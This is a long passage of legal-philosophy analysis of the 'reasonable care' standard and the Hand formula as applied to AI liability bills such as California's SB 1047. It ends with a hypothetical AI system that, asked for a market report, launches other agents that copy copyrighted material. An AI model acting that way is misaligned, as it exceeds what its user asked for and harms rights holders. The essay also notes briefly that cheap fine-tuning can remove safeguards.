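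John Gardner thought the law did not need to choose in advance. In *The Mysterious Case of the Reasonable Person* (2001), he argued that "reasonable" simply means "justified", and that asking what a reasonable person would do is a lawyer's roundabout way of asking whether someone's conduct was justified. On this view, a person acts reasonably if there was a reason for the action, no conflicting reason defeated it, and the person acted for that reason. Menlove had reasons to leave his hayrick alone, since moving it would have been a nuisance and he was insured, but the danger to Vaughan's cottages defeated those reasons.

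Gardner's account avoids circularity by making the reasonable person unnecessary. A judge could replace the phrase with "justified" and lose nothing. This does more than move the problem to another word, because the reasons that count against Menlove concern fire, cottages and the labour of moving hay, not reasonableness. The law takes these reasons from ordinary life rather than supplying its own. It therefore also takes on people's disagreements about them, which is why Gardner called his account the "open interpretation".

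Gardner was reviewing a book by the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who wanted something more definite. Ripstein's reasonable person shows appropriate regard for her own interests and those of others, and Ripstein saw this as a special public standard that does not depend on anyone's private moral beliefs. Gardner thought it added little, because a juror can't know how much regard is appropriate without already knowing which reasons there are and how much they weigh. Any definition that replaces "reasonable" with "appropriate", "prudent" or "acceptable" has the same problem. Such words are harmless if they direct a juror to the facts, but they don't make the decision easier.

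### Combining the average and the ideal

Tobia thinks that reasonableness is partly statistical and partly prescriptive. He compares it with what is normal. If the average amount of television people watch is very high, a normal amount is probably less than that, but more than would be best for them. In one of his experiments, participants thought that a reasonable delay before a criminal trial was 10 weeks, between the 17 weeks they thought was average and the 7 they thought was ideal.

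He also argues that the law should apply the standard this way, because judges originally meant the reasonable person to reflect both considerations, ordinary speakers still use "reasonable" that way, and the combination fits more areas of law than either account alone. The arguments from history and usage are better evidence of what the word means than of what courts should do. If every company in an industry skips an important test, it isn't obvious why that should lower the standard.

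The second step of the circularity argument also fails under the hybrid account, as it does under the other two, because people can estimate both an average and an ideal without first deciding what is reasonable. But the hybrid account doesn't specify how much each should count. Tobia describes several possibilities, including an average corrected towards the ideal and an ideal corrected towards the average. These could produce quite different standards for a company whose competitors are careless.

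### A kind of person

Zipursky argues that negligence law describes a kind of person, someone who is reasonably careful, rather than setting an acceptable level of risk. He rejects the Hand formula for this reason. He blames the American legal scholar Henry Terry for the opposite approach. Terry defined the reasonable person as someone who doesn't take unreasonable risks, which turned every case into a question about which risks are worth taking. Zipursky thinks the term "ordinary care" already has a meaning of its own.

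People seem to recognise careful people without calculating risks. A careful driver checks her mirrors and slows down near a school, and a careful farmer listens when his neighbours warn him about his hay. Zipursky's account, which he calls "moderation and mutuality", is roughly that the reasonable person is neither reckless nor obsessive, and takes the kind of care for others that she would expect from them. This account avoids circularity as long as people learn what carefulness is from examples and habits. It would become circular again if the only evidence of a careful character were that the person took reasonable care.

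The approach also works better for familiar activities. Most jurors have known careful drivers, but few have met anyone who has decided whether to release a frontier AI model. A juror could still recognise some general habits of careful people, such as checking before acting and not hiding bad results.

The legislature's choice of phrase also matters. California's SB 1047 contained both a duty of reasonable care and a ban on unreasonable risk, while New York's original RAISE Act had a similar ban but no such duty. Zipursky's account helps with California's duty of care but offers little help with New York's ban, which was about a level of risk.

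### Where a circle remains

A definition based on opinion can be circular if people form their opinions by guessing one another's. Miller avoids this in his model by counting only what each person thinks is acceptable, not what they believe others think. Without that restriction, each villager might consider the hay safe if the rest of the village did, without anyone examining the hay itself.

The explanatory summary of SB 1047 came close to a circular definition when it described an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. Suppose a juror has to apply that description to a one-in-10,000 chance that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon. If she imagines a reasonable person who also follows the description, that person has to imagine another reasonable person, and so on without end. The wording was bad, but a juror could still apply it by considering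 how many people the weapon might kill and what good the model would do.

Some legal thinkers accept the whole circularity argument and are not troubled by it. Zipursky reports that they believe "reasonable" means almost nothing and only determines who decides. On this view, a statute that requires reasonable care leaves the question to a jury or a regulator. That explains how the law can function with an empty phrase, but jurors who knew only that reasonable care was whatever they found reasonable would have nothing to look for. Jurors can work with the short instructions that American judges give them because they bring in reasons and experience from outside the courtroom, as the open accounts say they should.

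### How much does the reasonable person know?

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, two American criminal law theorists, developed a sceptical argument that does not depend on the definition's wording. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), they opposed punishing people for harm they did not realise they were risking.

A court that asks what a reasonable person would have done has to decide what that person knows. Suppose a driver parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake, and her car rolls into a fence. If the reasonable person knows and notices only what the driver did, they would also forget the handbrake. If they know everything, they would set it, but they would also avoid every other accident, including those nobody could have foreseen, so everyone who caused harm would be negligent.

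The court must therefore decide which facts the reasonable person knows. It might assume, for example, that she notices the slope but does not know about a hidden fault in the brake. Alexander and Ferzan argue that any such selection is arbitrary, and that the court decides the verdict by choosing the facts, since adding or removing a single fact can change whether the driver is at fault.

Assuming the imaginary driver is careful doesn't entirely solve this. Careful people forget handbrakes too, perhaps once in several thousand stops, and there may be no answer to whether a careful person would have forgotten on this particular afternoon. The court also can't simply measure the risk, because it must first decide whose knowledge counts. Someone who knew everything about Menlove's hay would have put the chance of fire at 100%, while someone who had never seen a hayrick might have put it near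 zero.

The argument is strong, but it applies only to people who did not have the danger in mind. Two people with the same information can act differently. A prudent man who knew exactly what Menlove knew, including the warnings and the insurance, could still have taken the rick down because he cared more about the cottages. Alexander and Ferzan would call Menlove's conduct reckless if he knew he was taking an unjustified risk, and they did not object to blaming people for recklessness.

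Many of an AI developer's choices are of this kind. A company that decides not to test whether its model can help make a pathogen may not know the answer, but it knows it hasn't run the test. A reasonable person who knew only that would have a reason to run it.

The sceptics have shown that no selection of facts is uniquely correct, but their argument about the forgotten handbrake requires every selection to be equally good. Nobody can name the minute at which a spill has been on a shop floor for too long, yet two minutes is plainly all right and two days is not. Similarly, a court would have better grounds for assuming that the imaginary driver can see and has an ordinary knowledge of hills than for assuming that she knows about a hidden fault.

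On Gardner's account, beliefs need justification just as actions do, and the law already judges the two separately. He pointed out that in the defence of provocation, a killer's loss of temper may be justified even though the killing was not. A court can similarly ask whether the driver had good reason not to think about the brake, given the slope in front of her and what she had learned about parking. It does not have to imagine a hypothetical person and guess what that person would have thought. Jurors may still disagree about how much attention she should have given the fence.

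There can also be practical reasons to hold many people to one standard. *Reasonableness* (Baker and Parameswaran, 2023) models two people working towards a goal, each of whom knows only his own cost of effort. A planner who knows both costs could set each person a separate standard, but mostly chooses a common one because it helps them coordinate and avoid wasted effort. The least able get a lower standard, but the most able never get a higher one. The model deals with the cost of effort, so it does not settle how much a reasonable person knows, and California treats teenage drivers less forgivingly than the planner would. Still, the model gives a reason to choose a point between the extremes.

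The strength of the argument also depends on the law's purpose. Alexander and Ferzan were concerned with blame and punishment, whereas an ordinary negligence claim decides who pays for the fence. It may be fair to make the driver pay even if she could not help forgetting, since otherwise her neighbour would have to. SB 1047's civil penalties, whose maximum tripled after a first violation, looked more like punishment, so the argument is stronger against them.

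The circularity objection is strongest when a model turns out to have a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. The word "reasonable" does not specify how much the developer should have known, and neither did SB 1047. A legislature could specify this in a sentence, for example by limiting the duty to dangers that tests then in use would have revealed. Colorado's repealed act partly did this by covering only "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks. A company's records might show what it knew, but a court would still have had to decide what it could reasonably have foreseen.

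## Whether a law can guide people who must first judge what is reasonable

"Reasonable care" can have a meaning and still be useless as an instruction. Suppose two engineers at an AI company disagree about whether three weeks is long enough to test a new model for dangerous abilities. The law requires them to take reasonable care, but both already meant to, so it doesn't settle their disagreement. This is a deeper version of the circularity charge because it applies even if the engineers understand the phrase. They still have to decide whether three weeks is enough before they can obey.

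### What an authority is for

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the theory behind this objection. He thought an authority, such as a court or a legislature, should serve the people it directs. For example, when a tree falls on the fence between two gardens, the neighbours might ask an arbitrator to decide who pays.

The arbitrator should base the decision on reasons that already apply to the neighbours, such as whose tree it was and what a new fence costs. Raz called this the dependence thesis, according to the extracts in MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes. He also thought an authority is normally justified if people comply better with those reasons by following its directives than by trying to weigh the reasons themselves. These neighbours are angry and remember the state of the tree differently, so they will probably do better to accept the arbitrator's figure.

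The arbitrator's decision then has to replace the neighbours' own views. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, calls this the pre-emption thesis. If the arbitrator awards £300 and one neighbour still thinks £200 would have been fair, he should not pay £250, because that would treat the award as just one more opinion to weigh against his own.

Raz concluded that people must be able to identify a directive without going back to the reasons it was meant to settle. Leiter Reports (2007), a philosophy blog, describes Raz's example of an arbitrator who tells the two sides only that he has made the correct decision. They can't act on this until they have worked out the correct decision themselves, which is what they had asked him to do.

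"Take reasonable care" seems to fail in the same way. The engineers need to know nothing about testing to tell that the legislature enacted those words. But to find out what the words require, they have to weigh the danger of the model against the cost of delay, which the legislature was supposed to have done for them. Another post on the blog, *On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View*, discusses a further condition, that a directive must express somebody's view of how people should act. A legislature that enacts a duty of reasonable care thinks developers ought to be careful, but it may have no view about the three weeks.

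Raz's condition would be too strict if it required every directive to settle every question. An arbitrator who rules that the tree's owner must pay "a fair price" for the fence settles who pays but not how much. SB 1047 likewise settled who had to take care and which harms they had to guard against, but left open how much care they had to take.

### Shapiro's objection from planning

Scott Shapiro made a related argument in *Legality* (2011), where he treated laws as plans for a whole community. People make plans partly so that they can stop deliberating. If three friends agree to meet at the station at six, they don't have to discuss the time again on the day. But this works only if they can find out what the plan is without repeating the deliberation. A plan to meet "at whatever time is best" would be useless, because they would still have to work out the best time. Similarly, if the two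 engineers are told to test a model "for as long as is reasonable", they must decide how long is reasonable before they know what the instruction requires.

Plans can be incomplete, though. The friends might fix the day and leave the restaurant until they are hungry. Shapiro thought that laws often work like this, and that lawmakers can be right to leave details to someone in a better position to judge. He saw a judge who fills the gap by moral reasoning as making a new plan, because the old one did not contain the answer. On his account, a duty of reasonable care can still be law, but the legislature has not planned how much testing developers should do. A court would decide that only after the testing was over, too late to guide it.

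Shapiro also thought that lawmakers can use plans to manage trust, leaving more discretion to people they trust and binding others with detailed rules. By that reasoning, it is odd to impose an open-ended duty on AI companies, since a legislature that fully trusted them would probably not have needed a bill. The duty makes more sense if a court makes the final decision about what is reasonable.

### Sending people to reasons outside the law

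Raz did not think such laws were defective. In "Incorporation by Law" (2004), he argued against philosophers who believe that a moral standard becomes part of the law whenever a law refers to it. A court can have a legal duty to apply a standard that is not part of its own law. For example, an English judge applies French rules to a contract governed by French law, but those rules do not become part of English law. In the same way, a duty of reasonable care can require developers and courts to consider ordinary reasons about danger and cost without making those reasons part of the law.

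He also thought many philosophers had the wrong starting point. Moral reasons always apply to people, including judges, and much of what law does is stop people from acting on some of them. A judge who has to enforce a fixed deadline can't excuse a late claim because the claimant deserves sympathy. If the law instead allows a "reasonable time", the judge can take that sympathy into account, since the word "reasonable" leaves existing reasons in place without adding new ones.

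This reply makes the duty coherent, but it means accepting that the legislature has given no guidance of its own on how much care is enough. A developer who was already careful learns nothing about that from the law. Gardner, who built on Raz's argument, called this passing the buck. The prospect of a penalty or an injunction does give a less careful developer a new reason to do what it should have done anyway. But to respond to that incentive, the developer still has to estimate how much care a court would expect.

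Sometimes a developer can't make that estimate. *A Puzzle about Vagueness, Reasons, and Judicial Discretion* (2022) discusses another condition from Raz, that something can be a reason for a person to act only if that person can know it. For a powerful new model, an afternoon of testing may plainly be too little and two years plainly enough, but there may be a range in between where nobody can know whether the testing is enough until a court decides. If four and five weeks both fall in that range, the condition implies that the duty gives a developer no reason to choose five weeks over four, though it can still rule out an afternoon.

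### Hart on conduct too varied to specify

H. L. A. Hart regarded the openness of "due care", another name for reasonable care, as a deliberate legal technique. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he argued that lawmakers can't foresee everything that will happen, so they can't settle every case in advance or fully decide what they want. A council might ban vehicles from a park to keep it quiet, with cars and buses in mind, and then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The council has not chosen between quiet and the child's fun, because it never thought about toy cars. A stricter definition of "vehicle" would have settled the case, but the council would have been choosing the answer "in the dark".

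What counts as reasonable care often depends on the circumstances. Stopping, looking and listening at a junction is usually a trivial burden for a driver, but not when a passenger is bleeding to death. Hart thought the purpose of the law was to secure precautions that would prevent substantial harm without sacrificing too much else, and that nobody could list beforehand everything a precaution might sacrifice. By contrast, lawmakers can simply prohibit killing and list exceptions such as self-defence, because few other facts change what people think of it.

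Hart acknowledged that people have to strike the balance themselves, "subject to correction by a court", and may find out only afterwards which specific actions the law required. He thought court decisions could gradually fill in the standard, much as a regulator does by writing rules, but only where later courts treat those decisions as precedents. American jury verdicts are not precedents, so they may be slow to fill in the standard.

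His defence also has a limit that matters for AI. He recommended leaving individuals to strike the balance where conduct varies a great deal but involves "familiar features of common experience", as driving does. For industries with special needs, he described another technique, in which the legislature sets a broad standard, such as a safe system of work, and an expert body studies the industry and turns the standard into rules. He wrote that it may be best to withhold penalties until that body has specified what the standard means.

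Training a frontier model looks more like the second kind of activity. SB 1047 only partly used the expert body Hart described. A state agency would have made binding rules about how much computing power brought a model under the bill, but developers would only have had to consider its guidance on how to be careful. Hart's argument therefore supports an AI duty less well than it supports ordinary negligence law. But as Anthropic pointed out in the summer of 2024, nobody yet knew which practices worked, so an agency asked to write detailed safety rules that year might have had to guess.

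Hart also pointed out that even very general standards have clear cases at the extremes. If a developer's own tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer would know without a regulator's guidance that releasing it with no safeguards was unreasonable. Hart warned, however, that the extremes seldom come up in practice and that the difficult cases lie between them.

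### Waldron on making people stop and think

Raz and Hart treat the open part of a standard as something lawmakers have left for others to decide. Jeremy Waldron thinks a standard can guide people even in that part. In his 2011 British Academy lecture, *Thoughtfulness and the Rule of Law*, he recalled New Zealand road signs that read "LSZ", for "Limited Speed Zone". They set no special limit for the zone and told drivers to choose a speed that suited the circumstances. A driver who sees one knows to check the weather and the road at that point, and to slow down if necessary.

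Waldron was answering a long line of critics, including the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had written that the decline of the rule of law could be told as the story of words like "reasonableness" entering legislation. Waldron thought this complaint relied on too crude an idea of guidance, in which people find out what a law specifies and then do it. He compares that sort of control to "herding cows with a cattle prod", a phrase Thomas Bustamante quotes in his 2024 review for Jotwell. People can also follow a law by reasoning about their situation, and Waldron argues that a law that relies on this ability respects them more.

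Standards can direct this thinking as well as start it. A ban on "inhuman" punishment makes officials consider some features of a punishment and ignore others, such as its low cost. "Reasonable" directs people much less, since almost anything can be a reason. The rest of SB 1047's wording gave developers more direction, because it required them to consider mass casualties and attacks on critical infrastructure but not whether a model was rude to its users.

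Waldron concedes that a driver still has to work out the right speed, but he replies that this thinking "might not take place" without the law. That claim about behaviour is plausible for a driver who passes a sign, but less certain for a large company, which might respond by asking its lawyers what would look careful. Anthropic spent months on its safety framework when no statute required one. A duty would matter more for companies that had not done such work, and Waldron's road sign example is not evidence of how they would react.

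Even honest deliberation about what is reasonable may not be enough to keep someone within the law. *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (Waldron, 2011) takes as its main example an old Ohio law against driving at an unreasonable speed. In *O'Mara v. State*, a prosecution over a fatal collision under an Ohio law of this kind, the defence objected that the law left the jury to decide whether the act was a crime at all. That is partly a complaint about fair notice, but it also points to a gap in Waldron's account, because a jury deliberating in a courtroom may disagree with what the driver decided on the road.

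Waldron has since accepted the point, writing in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* (2016) that words like "reasonable" work best when there is good reason to expect people and officials to apply them in the same way, and worst when there is good reason not to. Jurors share years of road experience with drivers but have much less in common with AI developers, so the concession weakens the case for the AI bills more than the case for the speed laws.

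Judges could narrow the gap by building up a list of what counts as careless, but Waldron fears that officials will consult the list and stop thinking about the standard behind it. An AI company could easily do the same with a list of approved tests and miss a danger that none of them measured. Still, a company facing a penalty of millions of dollars might reasonably prefer the list.

### Whether rules avoid the problem

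All this would count heavily against standards if rules didn't also require judgment. Hart's toy car example suggests that they do, and SB 1047's numerical thresholds are a better test of this because they look so exact.

Under the enrolled text of the California bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) would initially have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The company would have calculated that cost from the average market price of cloud computing, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Cloud providers charge different prices and give discounts for long contracts, so a company might have reached $9.6 million by averaging one set of prices and $10.8 million by averaging another. With the lower figure, it would not have created a new covered model. The $100 million threshold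 for training a model from scratch had the same wording, so even the bill's main numerical threshold partly depended on the judgement of the companies it was meant to regulate.

The bill's numerical thresholds also left a gap. Its duties extended to "derivatives" of a covered model, including some fine-tuned copies. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Under the bill's literal wording, a copy fine-tuned for $200,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative, even though cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. This was probably a drafting mistake, and a judge would have had to choose between the wording and its likely purpose, as the council must with the toy car.

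Exact numbers can be arbitrary too. Waldron (2015), in *How to Do Things with Standards*, gives the example of the American rule that a president must be at least 35, though nothing important separates 35 from 34 and a half. Lawmakers sometimes soften a number by adding a standard. *Section 4511.21 Speed limits* of the Ohio Revised Code (2017) listed speeds that were only "prima-facie lawful", meaning lawful unless shown otherwise, and banned driving faster or slower than was "reasonable or proper".

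But a rule often requires less judgement than a standard does. A company estimating the cost of fine-tuning has to establish a fact about prices, and if it had spent $2 million or $60 million on computing, it would be far enough from the threshold that it would hardly need an estimate. Whether three weeks of testing is enough depends partly on how much danger to other people is acceptable, which isn't a factual question. Defenders of standards are right that rules don't remove judgement, but a duty of reasonable care still guides developers less well than a number does.

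SB 1047 would have used both a standard and rules, by making each company turn the standard into rules for its own staff. The safety protocol would have had to state its requirements "in an objective manner", so the two engineers could have settled their argument by looking up the testing period. That would satisfy Raz's condition for the engineers. The company's managers would still have had to choose the period, and they could not have been sure that a court would find their choice reasonable, because the bill made the quality of the protocol "relevant but not conclusive" in judging the company's care.

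### What the duty does when it settles little

A developer with a duty of reasonable care first decides for itself how long to test a model, but a court can later disagree. Even if the developer sincerely believes three weeks is enough, it can still be wrong in law. The judges rejected Menlove's argument that he should be held only to his own best judgement. Under that test, nobody could have corrected him as long as he was sincere.

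The duty also rules out some ways of reaching the decision. Raz called a reason not to act on certain other reasons an "exclusionary reason", and reasonable care supplies a few of these. A company may consider what a delay would cost, but it must not treat strangers' deaths as unimportant because they are not its customers, or take less care because it is insured. Neither the economic nor the Kantian definition would let it ignore harm to outsiders. The engineers may still be unable to choose between three weeks and four, but they know they must not choose three on the grounds that victims would never trace the harm to the company.

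Finally, the company has to be able to defend its answer to somebody else. Bustamante's review stresses Waldron's idea that law treats people as able to account for how they regulate their own conduct. SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to give such an account every year. The officer would have had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm, and explain how they had checked the company's compliance, including which materials they had reviewed. Managers who have to write this down may notice that the launch date is their only reason for choosing three weeks.

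A legislature can require companies to explain themselves without imposing a duty of care, as California did in SB 53. Under a duty of reasonable care, a court could believe a company's entire explanation and still find that three weeks was too short.

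## Weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk

Two engineers who disagree about whether three weeks of testing is enough could compare the cost of a fourth week with the harm it would probably prevent. The Hand formula is based on this comparison. It is named after Learned Hand, the American judge who expressed it algebraically in a 1947 case about a sunken barge.

### The sinking of the *Anna C*

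In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, had to divide the cost of a lost barge and her cargo of flour. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. The tug *Carroll* came to move another barge nearby. Two men from the tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines to the pier badly, and the wind and tide carried all six barges downriver. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Nobody noticed the leak because the bargee, who was supposed to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Two tugs close by had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but she tipped over, lost the flour and sank.

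The men who had adjusted the lines were at fault. The harder question was whether the barge's owner, the Conners Company, should bear part of the loss because its bargee was away. Hand went through thirteen earlier decisions, most of them about unattended vessels, and found no general rule. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depended on three things that varied from case to case. An owner was liable if

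B < P × L

where B is the burden of adequate precautions, P is the probability that the barge will break away, and L is the injury she will do if she does.

Hand introduced the algebra with the word "possibly" and reasoned in words, without putting figures into it. A barge was more dangerous in a storm or a crowded harbour, but "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and he had to go ashore sometimes. In January 1944 the harbour was full of wartime traffic and the days were short, so it was easy to foresee that somebody would do hurried and careless work. The court held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless he had an excuse. It took this bargee's made-up story as evidence that he had none. The judges left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, which the custom of the harbour might settle. Conners had to absorb a third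 of the loss from the sinking.

### One precaution at a time

Hand defined P as the chance that the barge would break away, which does not quite fit his own case. He accepted that a bargee on board would not have stopped the *Anna C* from breaking loose, because the two men would have ignored his protests. But the bargee would have gone below, found the leak and called for help, which would have reduced the chance that the damaged barge would sink. Conners therefore recovered the whole cost of the collision damage and lost money only on the sinking.

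In Jaeger's statement of the formula, P is how much the probability of harm rises if the defendant leaves out a particular precaution, and B is the cost of that precaution alone. The formula does not include a company's total spending on safety or the total risk.

The legal scholar Mark Grady called the missing step an "untaken precaution". In a 1989 article that Jaeger quotes, he wrote that the key question for courts is which precautions the defendant could have taken but did not. The claimant names a step, and the court compares what the defendant did with what would probably have happened if the defendant had also taken it. Pandya's (2025) teaching handout, *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, likewise starts with the question of which precautions the lawyer can prove the defendant should have adopted.

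A claimant's choice of precaution can decide the case, because it must be one that was cheap enough to be worth taking and would have prevented the accident. The house painter's missing hook would have cost almost nothing, but it would not have helped if a lorry had knocked the ladder over. An assistant holding the bucket all day might have saved the car even then, but would have cost more than the risk justified.

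Courts can occasionally use real figures to weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk. Jaeger describes a 1988 case in which a company called Zapata had lost money to forged cheques. Zapata argued that its bank should have examined the signature on every cheque, not just a small random sample. Examining them all would have cost the bank about $125,000 more a year and prevented few, if any, additional losses. Zapata replied that the bank's savings were irrelevant, but the court disagreed and the bank won.

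### A hypothetical test

The figures in this example are invented. A developer is about to release an AI model that has a 0.5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, an expected loss of $5 million. One more test before release would cost $2 million. The result depends on how much the test would reduce the risk:

| | Effective test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm without the test | 0.5% | 0.5% |
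| Chance of harm with the test | 0.2% | 0.47% |
| Reduction | 0.3 percentage points | 0.03 percentage points |
| Expected harm prevented | $3 million | $300,000 |
| Cost of the test | $2 million | $2 million |
| Leaving it out is | negligent | not negligent |

A $2 million test breaks even if it lowers the probability of a $1 billion harm by 0.2 percentage points, since that reduction is worth $2 million. Anyone who instead compared the $2 million with the whole $5 million risk would wrongly blame the developer for omitting the weak test.

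Grouping precautions can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the claimant demands the effective test plus a $3 million audit that would have prevented another $500,000 of expected harm. The package costs $5 million and prevents $3.5 million of expected harm. It fails even though the test passes by itself, so a good lawyer would ask only for the test.

### Where the estimates would come from

The developer in this example is negligent if the reduction is 0.3 points but not if it is 0.03, and nobody has measured the reduction. A bank handles so many cheques that it can count the forgeries it misses, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

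A clean record would not help much either. If every model so far had carried the same risk and none had caused a catastrophe, it would take about 1,500 releases to be 95% confident that the chance per release was below 0.2%, a level too low for even a perfect test to be worth $2 million. Thirty releases would rule out only chances above about 10%. New models also differ from old ones in the abilities that worry people most, so the old record is a poor guide to their risk.

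An expert could instead calculate the probability from separate estimates. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a dangerous ability and, if it does, a 50% chance that somebody will use it to cause the harm unless the developer removes it. A test that would find the ability 60% of the time reduces the risk by 0.3 percentage points, while one that would find it only 6% of the time reduces the risk by 0.03. The developer might be able to measure the test's success rate by trying it on models with known dangers, but the other two figures would still be mostly guesswork.

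These calculations also assume that the developer would act on the test result. If its managers would have ignored half of all bad results, the effective test would prevent only $1.5 million of expected harm, and omitting it would no longer be negligent. A court would be unlikely to let a company benefit from its own indifference, so it would have to assume that the managers would have responded as reasonable people do. The calculation therefore still depends on the reasonable person standard it was supposed to replace.

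The size of the harm matters just as much as its probability. If the model could do $10 billion of damage instead of $1 billion, even the weak test would prevent an expected $3 million of harm, so the developer should have run it. If a million people might die and the court valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion, and the test would be worth running if it reduced the probability of that loss by one in five million. No jury could distinguish that reduction from one in fifty million, which would be too small to justify the test's cost.

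Even the burden can be hard to determine. It includes the benefits the defendant gives up as well as the money it spends, and Jaeger notes that scholars disagree about whether to count only the defendant's costs or everyone's. Suppose the test delays the release and the developer loses $5 million in profit to a competitor. The burden on the developer is then $7 million. But much of the lost profit has gone to the competitor, so the cost to society may be closer to $2 million. The effective test prevents $3 million of expected harm, which is less than the burden on the developer but may be more than the cost to society.

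Supporters of the formula have long known about these problems. In 1949 Hand accepted that courts often could not put a number on any of the three factors. Richard Posner, a judge who did much to popularise the formula, wrote in 1987 that juries might have to make rough judgements for many years, "intuiting rather than measuring" the factors, because the parties did not give them the figures. The parties could solve that problem with better evidence in a case about cheques, but an AI developer can't give jurors a frequency for something that has never happened.

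### The decision to build the model

Courts rarely find people negligent merely for choosing to carry on an activity. An injured pedestrian can argue that a driver should have braked sooner, but the court will not normally ask whether the journey was worth making. Similarly, someone harmed by an AI model could point to a missing test or safeguard, but would have much more trouble arguing that the developer should never have built the model.

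The untaken precaution would then be not building the model, and the burden would be the loss of every benefit it was expected to bring to its users, its owners and everyone else. A jury would have to compare those benefits with all the harm the model might do, which is far harder than estimating the cost of one test.

A developer can therefore take every precaution that is worth its cost and still leave other people with a large risk. In the example, running the effective test leaves a 0.2% chance of a $1 billion harm, which is an expected loss of $2 million. Under negligence law, the developer would not have to pay for that harm if it happened. Strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm however careful it was, would give the developer a reason to consider the expected loss before deciding whether to start at all. SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk and the FRONTIER Act's test of a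 whole model's benefits both came closer to covering that decision.

### What jurors hear

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the "primary factors" in deciding whether someone took reasonable care. Most American jurors never hear about these factors. *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence* (Kelley and Wendt, 2002) examined the pattern instructions, the standard wording judges use to explain the law to jurors, in the 48 states that had them. Most defined negligence as a lack of ordinary care, and ordinary care as what a reasonably careful or prudent person would do. Michigan's instructions told jurors that the law does not say what such a person would do, and added, "That is for you to decide."

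Several states mentioned foreseeable risk, but only Louisiana set out a cost-benefit test, and judges could leave it out. That test was broader than Hand's formula because it let jurors consider how important the defendant's activity was to society. Other states told jurors that greater danger calls for greater care, which covers the risk in Hand's formula but not the cost of the precaution.

The untaken precaution has a clearer role in court than the comparison of its cost with the risk. The Illinois instructions included a form on which the judge lists the specific failings the claimant alleges, such as not keeping a proper lookout. Jurors there know which precaution they are judging, even though nobody tells them to make that comparison.

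Kelley and Wendt concluded that jurors would probably understand these instructions as a question about the behavior of careful people in their community. They based this on the wording, not on an experiment, and states may have changed their instructions since 2002. Their conclusion also doesn't rule out that jurors weigh costs and benefits without being told to.

Jaeger tested that reply in five experiments, in which 1,046 Americans read short cases that stated all three figures. In one case, a farmer chose a cheaper method that could cause a landslide and destroy a neighbour's barn. The safer method cost either $6 or $100,000 more, the chance of a landslide was 0.2% or 20%, and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000. As the formula predicts, people were more likely to find the farmer negligent when the safer method was worth its cost. But a higher probability of harm also made them more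 likely to do so, whether or not the precaution was worth taking. About 44% found the farmer negligent for refusing to spend $100,000 to avoid a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, an expected loss of $800.

The same pattern appeared when Jaeger did the arithmetic for the participants, so they were not just avoiding the sums. Only one experiment had a company as defendant. The company ran a cricket club, and the cost of safety netting made no significant difference. That result could be due to chance. If it holds more widely, an AI developer might not persuade many jurors by proving that a test was too expensive.

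### Zipursky's and Keating's objections

The formula's supporters make two claims for it, both of which critics reject. As Jotwell's *Does the Hand Formula Express Efficiency or Justice or Both* explains, supporters say that it describes how juries and judges understand negligence, and that it is a good test because it keeps the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible.

Zipursky, in *Sleight of hand* (2007), says the Hand formula is perhaps the most central idea in many first-year tort courses, but he prefers the test of ordinary care. By that test, a barge owner should leave somebody aboard in a busy harbour because careful people do, whatever the expected loss. Gregory Keating, a professor of law and philosophy, wrote in 1996 that the formula did not seem to dominate American negligence practice. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'* (2003),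 goes further and attributes this kind of balancing test to legal academics, who put it into the first *Restatement*.

The jury instructions largely support these critics, and the experiments support them in part. Participants cared whether a precaution was worth its cost, so the formula describes part of how they judged, but leaves out a good deal.

Keating's moral objection draws on social contract theory, which concerns the terms that free and equal people could accept from one another. Someone who skips a precaution to save her own money, at a risk only to herself, may be making a sensible trade-off. But when a developer saves the money and strangers bear the risk, using the formula means weighing the savings against the risk as if both fell to the same person.

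In *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, Atiq (2026) asks why courts should add up everyone's burdens and everyone's losses when there are other ways to compare people's interests. Suppose a safeguard would cost each of three million users $1 and would save one person from a one-in-five chance of death. If a court values a life at $10 million, the safeguard costs $3 million and prevents an expected loss of $2 million, so the Hand formula does not require it. Comparing each user's burden individually with that person's risk would require the safeguard, because $1 is trivial next to a one-in-five chance of death.

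This is a serious objection to adding up dollars, but the alternatives also require estimates of the risk. A jury that compared people one at a time would still need to know whether the chance of death was one in five or one in five million. So would an inspector applying the British workplace test, which requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

### Judgement in the estimates

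Some recent writing on AI liability is about finding evidence of what a developer failed to do. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine how an AI system works and use its "safety architecture" as a proxy for the standard of care. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches other AI agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. A claimant might argue from the system's design that the developer should have made it ask a person before launching new agents.

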